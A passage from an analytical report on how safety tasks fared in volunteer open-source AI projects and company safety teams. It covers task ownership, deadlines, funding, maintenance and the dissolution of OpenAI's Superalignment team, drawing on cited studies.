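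OpenAI's internal moderation model, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the released model as a moderation model already used in important products. This is a slight overstatement, because OpenAI lists Safety Reasoner as a separate model, and Safety Reasoner scored higher than the released model on this test.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the new models are too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. It uses smaller classifiers to select what the larger model checks. For languages other than English, OpenAI tested only general knowledge in a chat setting, so those results do not show how well the models moderate content in those languages.

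### Seventy-five people for a day

ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held a hackathon in San Francisco on December 8, 2025, to try out these and other open safety models. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that 75 people attended from companies, universities and non-profits. Yacine Jernite, who had led the work on BigScience's dataset, represented Hugging Face. Participants could write policies, test models or build applications, and OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its services.

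Some teams studied questions that OpenAI's own tests had left open. One team examined, with a focus on humanitarian aid, what happens when the policy or prompt is not in English. Another asked the model to judge controversial statements without any policy, to find out what preferences it already had. Others built a tool to help staff review appeals, or looked for signs of distress in transcribed speech. Chang and colleagues link to the code for several projects but do not say who would turn any of it into a maintained tool.

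By then, people were downloading gpt-oss-safeguard more than 40,000 times a month. Chang and colleagues count 90.5 million monthly downloads for an older classifier that only detects sexual images, so most demand may still be for small, narrow tools. Companies tried gpt-oss-safeguard again, with OpenAI's support, at a 2026 child-safety hackathon, according to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*.

ROOST's other tools are now in practical use. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports more than 50 million events a day on platforms such as the social network Bluesky, and contributors from many organizations. Coop reached version 1.0 in June 2026, and ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* describes how a small team uses it. These are ROOST's own accounts, and they contain more information about how the tools are used than about how much harm they prevent.

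### Who chooses and who pays

| | Aurora-M | ROOST |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses tasks | The developers, guided by the executive order | Staff and a technical committee, after public discussion |
| Who gets paid | No known pay for the volunteers; Ontocord supported the project | Staff; some outside contributors probably take part through their jobs |
| Who maintains the result | The group, with occasional updates to the data | ROOST for Coop and Osprey; OpenAI for improved versions of gpt-oss-safeguard |
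| Dependence on companies | GPT-4 drafted answers, and most requests came from Anthropic's data | Companies gave money, software and models |

Aurora-M's volunteers got their safety work into a model that people could download, whereas the work of Open Assistant's volunteers had stalled. Aurora-M's volunteers had chosen a task that a handful of people could finish in a few months. ROOST is weaker evidence about volunteers because it can pay people to finish and maintain its work. It also has not tried the harder task of training a large model.

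Both projects were exposed to outside agendas. Aurora-M's developers cite a warning that whoever writes the first standards will put their own values first, a "first-mover advantage", and they invited others to challenge their choices. The worry about ROOST is that companies will donate tools for the problems they already have, and that harms that matter less to them, or that they cause, will get less attention. A small platform that uses a free tool may also take on its makers' idea of what moderation is for.

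Users of gpt-oss-safeguard can write their own rules, and ROOST emphasizes that nobody can withdraw the published model. ROOST also promises to keep versions of its tools without AI available, and to let organizations customize the software and run it on their own computers. These measures mean that users do not have to accept a company's rules, but they do not determine which tools ROOST builds next, and only OpenAI can decide whether to publish something as good as Safety Reasoner.

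In November 2026 ROOST announced independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. If the study includes tools from ROOST's own backers and reports poor results for them, that will be better evidence of independence from those backers than an open license.

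## What happened to safety tasks across the projects

The table lists the main safety tasks that can be traced across the volunteer projects. It leaves out ROOST because paid staff lead its work.

| Project | Task | Proposed by | Named person responsible? | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Data statement for the Pile | The Pile's authors | No | None | Dropped |
| EleutherAI | Tuned lens | Nostalgebraist, Ostrovsky and Biderman | Yes, later Belrose | None | Delivered after a stall |
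| EleutherAI | Pythia models | Biderman | Yes | None | Delivered |
| EleutherAI | Alignment experiments in Minetest | Huebner | Yes, Huebner | December 2022 for a first set of tests | Game world delivered, experiments dropped |
| EleutherAI | Misspecified models; verifiable computation | Huebner | No | None | Dropped |
| EleutherAI | Methods and software for latent knowledge | Belrose and others | Yes | None | Research delivered, upkeep transferred |
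| EleutherAI | Filtering out dangerous biology | O'Brien, Casper and others | Yes | None known | Delivered |
| CarperAI | 70-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback | CarperAI and partners | No | None published | Substituted |
| CarperAI and others | Software for RLHF | Each group separately | Yes, for most tools | None | Duplicated; trlX no longer maintained |
| BigScience | Removing personal data from BLOOM's training text | Privacy group | Yes, five chairs | Supercomputer booking | Substituted for web text, dropped for the rest; muliwai transferred |
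| BigScience | Bias tests in many languages | Bias group | Yes, Névéol | BLOOM's release | Substituted, then transferred to SHADES |
| BigScience | License with use restrictions | Legal groups | Not known | BLOOM's release | Delivered; no known enforcement |
| BigCode | Detector for personal data | BigCode's team | A team with paid staff | StarCoder's training | Delivered |
| Open Assistant | Data for safety models (issue 2044) | Probably ES | Yes, ES | None | Delivered |
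| Open Assistant | Safety classifier in the public chat | LAION's safety team | No | "Soon" after April 2023 | Classifier delivered, use in the chat dropped |
| Open Assistant | Moderating conversations | The organizers | A team of moderators | No end date | Delivered until the project closed |
| Open Assistant | Ranking the models' own answers | The organizers | No | None | Dropped |
| LAION | Removing illegal images | LAION's members | Not known | None | First attempts incomplete; known images removed in 2024 with outside help |
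| Aurora-M | Safety examples for training | The developers | Yes, five reviewers | None known | Delivered |

The table includes only tasks that left enough of a record to follow, so it can't show how often projects abandoned safety work. Finished work leaves papers and code, while an idea mentioned once in a chat may leave no record. Some of the tasks attracted attention because something went wrong. The tasks also range in size from a document of a few pages to years of research.

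Some of the tasks marked "dropped" may only have paused, as work on the tuned lens once did. For *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), Coelho and Valente wrote to developers of popular GitHub projects that had gone a year without a change. Of the 118 who answered, 17 said they were still maintaining the project. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of dormant scientific software, cites earlier research that distinguishes "sleeping" contributors from "dead" ones and warns that activity counts often mix up the two.

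### Deadlines

BigScience's privacy filter is the best example of a deadline changing a safety task. The Pile's data statement had no deadline, and it never appeared.

Deadlines may affect how a task fails more than whether it fails. As the supercomputer booking approached, somebody at BigScience had to choose between a crude filter and none, and chose the crude one. Nobody at Open Assistant had to make such a choice about the classifier. Self-imposed deadlines seem to matter less, since the Minetest team missed its target date for the first tests and carried on.

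For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, including EleutherAI and BigScience. They report that collaborators need to join early because training a base model takes extensive planning, and a late partnership can change the experiments and the allocation of resources. Adding a safety tool late can probably disrupt a project in the same way, even if the tool works.

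The interviews also show who could act when BigScience ran short of time. According to Linåker and colleagues, between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full time, only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. Akiki and colleagues describe decisions by consensus, which is compatible with this account because people can seek consensus until time runs out. But the full-time workers and Hugging Face's role make BigScience weaker evidence of what volunteers can finish by themselves. An EleutherAI interviewee, commenting on BigScience, thought committees were a very inefficient way to govern research.

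### People who leave

Losing important people puts a project's work at risk but does not always end it. Work on trlX stopped within months of Castricato's departure from CarperAI. EleutherAI also lost its founders, but it then did more alignment research than before.

Software researchers measure this danger with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by identifying the main contributors to at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects. In 315 projects, or 16%, all the core developers had left. Of these, 128 recovered, usually because a single new developer took over. Most of the developers who revived projects arrived within a year.

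Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those projects attracted a new one. These figures suggest that the problem is real for most projects, despite the paper's title.

The two studies' results differ so much partly because they counted different things. Avelino and colleagues considered a developer gone only if the project's latest change came at least a year after that developer's last one. Their 16% abandonment figure therefore doesn't include projects where everybody stopped at the same time.

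A survey of developers who had rescued projects received 33 replies. About half of those who gave a motive said they did it because they were using the software themselves. The most common barrier was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the original code.

Fewer people may take over abandoned safety tasks than other abandoned software, although neither study tested this. A programmer whose company relies on a library has a good reason to fix it. Someone whose phone number is in a training dataset may have a better reason to want a working privacy filter, but probably doesn't know that the dataset exists.

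### Tasks without an owner

Some safety tasks may have been dropped because no named person was responsible for them. Open Assistant's classifier fits this explanation, since no named person had the job of putting it into the chatbot. Minetest doesn't fit, because its alignment experiments didn't happen even though the project had Huebner and five helpers. BigScience's privacy group also had named people in charge, with five chairs.

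Most of the delivered tasks in the table have a named owner, which may make ownership look more important than it is. The names often come from papers and merged code, which exist because somebody finished the work. If a volunteer had privately agreed to write the Pile's data statement and given up after a week, the ownership entry would still be "No".

EleutherAI later found a simple way to avoid accepting tasks that nobody would lead. Its interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that people often suggest projects that the staff have no time for. The staff then ask, "Would you like to be in charge of it?" This doesn't guarantee a result, but it prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else has taken the job.

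EleutherAI lets anyone who wants to lead an experiment do so, but its core team makes the final decisions about its most widely used software, the training library and the program for testing models. The team keeps this control because thousands of people depend on these tools and a careless change could break their work.

### Work without an end

Open Assistant's moderators had work that never ended, and the organizers eventually couldn't keep the team going. trlX needed regular repairs that nobody made. A short task can be dropped just as easily as an ongoing one, as the Pile's data statement was.

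In January 2026, after Open Assistant had finished, the European Open Source AI Index still listed the project's data, model weights and training code as available, but some of the training logs that recorded its hardware had gone offline.

*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 tools for finding or reducing unfair bias and found that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years. Projects with ties to industry or other organizations outside universities were maintained most consistently.

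*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools that test whether a model still works when its input changes, including when an attacker changes it. On January 21, 2026, five of the tools had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. The estimated chance of a tool remaining active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. The median time to inactivity was about 3.4 years.

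Popularity was a poor guide to whether a project was still maintained. CleverHans, a library for attacking models to test them, had more than 6,400 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) but was inactive. Some inactive tools may still work well, but a robustness test that nobody updates may miss new attacks, and users whose models pass it may feel safer than they should.

Neither study compared safety tools with similar tools for other purposes, and ordinary projects often fade early too. Among the projects in Nourry and colleagues' sample that lost all their core developers, 70% did so within the first three years. The studies measured different things, so their figures can't show whether people abandon safety tools sooner than other software.

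The most obvious remedy for volunteers leaving is to pay someone to do the work. Masakhane, a volunteer community that works on African languages, decided to hire a community manager because the volunteers doing the job kept leaving. Hugging Face's paid developers kept TRL going. Pay makes it easier to replace someone who leaves, which matters more for moderation or maintenance than for a single paper.

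### Money and legal authority

LAION and BigCode needed more than goodwill. LAION needed partners with legal access to lists of known images, and BigCode's detector depended on paid labeling.

But several tasks that needed little money also failed. Writing the data statement would have mainly taken time, and running Open Assistant's classifier would have added little to the cost of its chatbot. Aurora-M's volunteers edited and checked their safety examples without a large budget. Money did not guarantee success either. CarperAI had a rich sponsor, but its large model never appeared.

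Of the 118 developers who answered Coelho and Valente's question about funding, 82 had received none. This is weak evidence that lack of money ended their projects, because the survey didn't ask developers of thriving projects the same question. Many successful open-source projects have no funding either.

### The rush to release

Open Assistant launched its chatbot before the classifier was in place, which would make sense if the project had set safety work aside in its hurry to release.

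EleutherAI's first GPT-Neo models, which are not in the table, are a counterexample. The group was in no hurry to release them and still mentioned no test for harm. More time would have helped only if someone had wanted to use it for testing.

Competition may harm a project more after a release, by making the project seem pointless. Coelho and Valente collected 154 explanations for why work had stopped, drawn from developers and project pages. A stronger competitor and loss of interest each came up 30 times, and lack of time came up 27 times. In 17 cases the developers considered the project finished. Competition from newer kinds of agent may also have contributed to the end of the Minetest work.

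Open models lose people's attention especially quickly. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face that describes users as "nomadic", gathering around a new model and then moving on to the next. People often discover safety faults only after using a model for a while, and by then many of those who might have fixed them have left.

### Doubts about whether the work mattered

Some volunteers skipped safety tasks because they thought the tasks were wrong or useless. EleutherAI left most objectionable text in the Pile on principle, and LAION tagged sexual images instead of removing them all. BigScience's members, however, had agreed to remove personal data but only partly did so.

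Doubt had a larger role in the project that Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. They interviewed 11 people involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The project's leaders publicly opposed using it for pornography without consent. The leaders discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify fake videos, but decided against both.

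Their main reason was that anyone can read open-source code, remove a safeguard and share the altered version. Some users might then move to a copy whose community had no ethical rules. The project's license also let people use the software for any purpose. Some participants argued that restricting their program would achieve little because other deepfake programs existed.

One participant disagreed because many people who want to make such videos are not programmers, so a filter would stop a lot of them even if an expert could remove it. This is a strong reply, because a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone. It doesn't address the worry about a rival community, but how serious that worry is depends on how many users would leave.

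The leaders chose a social safeguard instead. They refused to help people make pornographic deepfakes and banned those who asked. This suited volunteers, who could decide how to spend their time, but it did nothing about users who didn't say what they were making. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, but ignored this because the reports helped to fix bugs.

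Outside pressure also influenced the project. GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Google had removed it from search results. The leaders adopted a code of conduct partly to get the login requirement lifted. Volunteers without an employer may still depend on a company that hosts their work and can demand changes.

Widder and colleagues chose this project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they relied mainly on what participants told them, so their study is a poor guide to how often volunteers reject safeguards. But it does show a gap in the table, which includes only tasks that somebody proposed and the group at least seemed to accept. The table may therefore miss safeguards that members discussed and rejected.

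The deepfake developers' argument also doesn't explain what happened at Open Assistant. One of them noted that a service running on its own servers can filter what users submit. Open Assistant's free public chatbot was such a service, so its users could not have removed the classifier. People who downloaded the models could have run them without it, but a working classifier would still have made the public chatbot safer.

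### Getting finished work into use

None of these explanations covers the whole table, and most tasks had more than one problem. The clearest pattern is in what still had to happen after someone finished a piece of safety work. Belrose could publish the tuned lens as soon as it worked, and ES needed only a maintainer's approval for a dataset. But Muliwai had to fit into BigScience's preparation of a huge training set, Blade2Blade had to become part of a running chat service, and LAION's filter needed comparisons with lists that belonged to other organizations.

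These tasks were hard to integrate, in Benkler's sense of the term. BigCode succeeded because the same team controlled the detector and the training data, and had staff to connect them. There were exceptions to this pattern. EleutherAI could have published the data statement without anyone else's help, and Huebner's team didn't need permission to run experiments in its own game world.

Linåker and colleagues found a similar division in the projects they studied. Developers collaborated relatively little in the open after training a base model, when they fine-tuned it, ran RLHF and added safeguards. Most groups did this work internally because it was difficult, changed quickly and could reveal competitive secrets. Testing was the most collaborative part of this stage because developers relied heavily on shared benchmarks.

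The projects also duplicated software, as the RLHF groups did. A Hugging Face developer said it would be nice if everyone contributed to one training program, but groups had different needs. Some wanted software ready for commercial use, while others wanted something small and easy to experiment with. Duplication therefore doesn't always mean that people failed to talk to each other.

Volunteers can still contribute safety data when a project has set up a way to collect it. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that builds language models, collected more than 60,000 survey responses about toxic text from its community. It had about 100 active members on Discord, and its founders made the main decisions about training. The survey work resembles Open Assistant's ranking and moderation work.

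The interview study provides limited evidence about safety. Its questions were about collaboration in general, not about safety tasks that people had dropped. It included some projects because many people had downloaded or adapted their models, and added others to cover more community efforts. It usually relied on one developer per project, so it provides more evidence about the views of people near the center than about volunteers who left. One of the study's four authors worked at Hugging Face, which took part in several of the projects.

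### Safety teams at companies

Companies also close safety teams. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

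When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received its promised share of that computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that the work could continue.

Some of the team's work continued. The team had published a study, co-written by EleutherAI co-founder Leo Gao, of whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Gao then led a large interpretability study at OpenAI, published in June 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic to work on similar problems. By the table's standards, the team delivered some research and transferred some of the rest, while OpenAI dropped the four-year program in its original form.

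Other companies made similar changes. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI.

Unlike the volunteers, the Superalignment team had salaries, well-known leaders and a goal with a public deadline. It still depended on other people in the company for computing power, much as muliwai's developers depended on those who prepared BLOOM's data. The departures and Leike's complaint about products also match two of the explanations for the volunteers' troubles. So an employer and a budget don't guarantee that safety work will survive.

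The comparison can't show whether companies or volunteers drop more safety tasks, because news reports about companies usually describe whole teams, while the table covers individual tasks. A company that closes a team can reassign its members and tell them to continue the work, perhaps without announcing it. Nobody can reassign volunteers who stop, but anyone can look for their unfinished code and continue it.

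Publicity also distorts the comparison between companies and volunteer projects. Journalists notice when a famous researcher resigns from OpenAI, but they rarely hear about a privacy test that a product manager cancels. In a volunteer project, a cancelled test might stay listed in a public tracker for years. A fair comparison would follow similar tasks in both kinds of organization from the day somebody proposed them, which would require internal records that companies seldom release.
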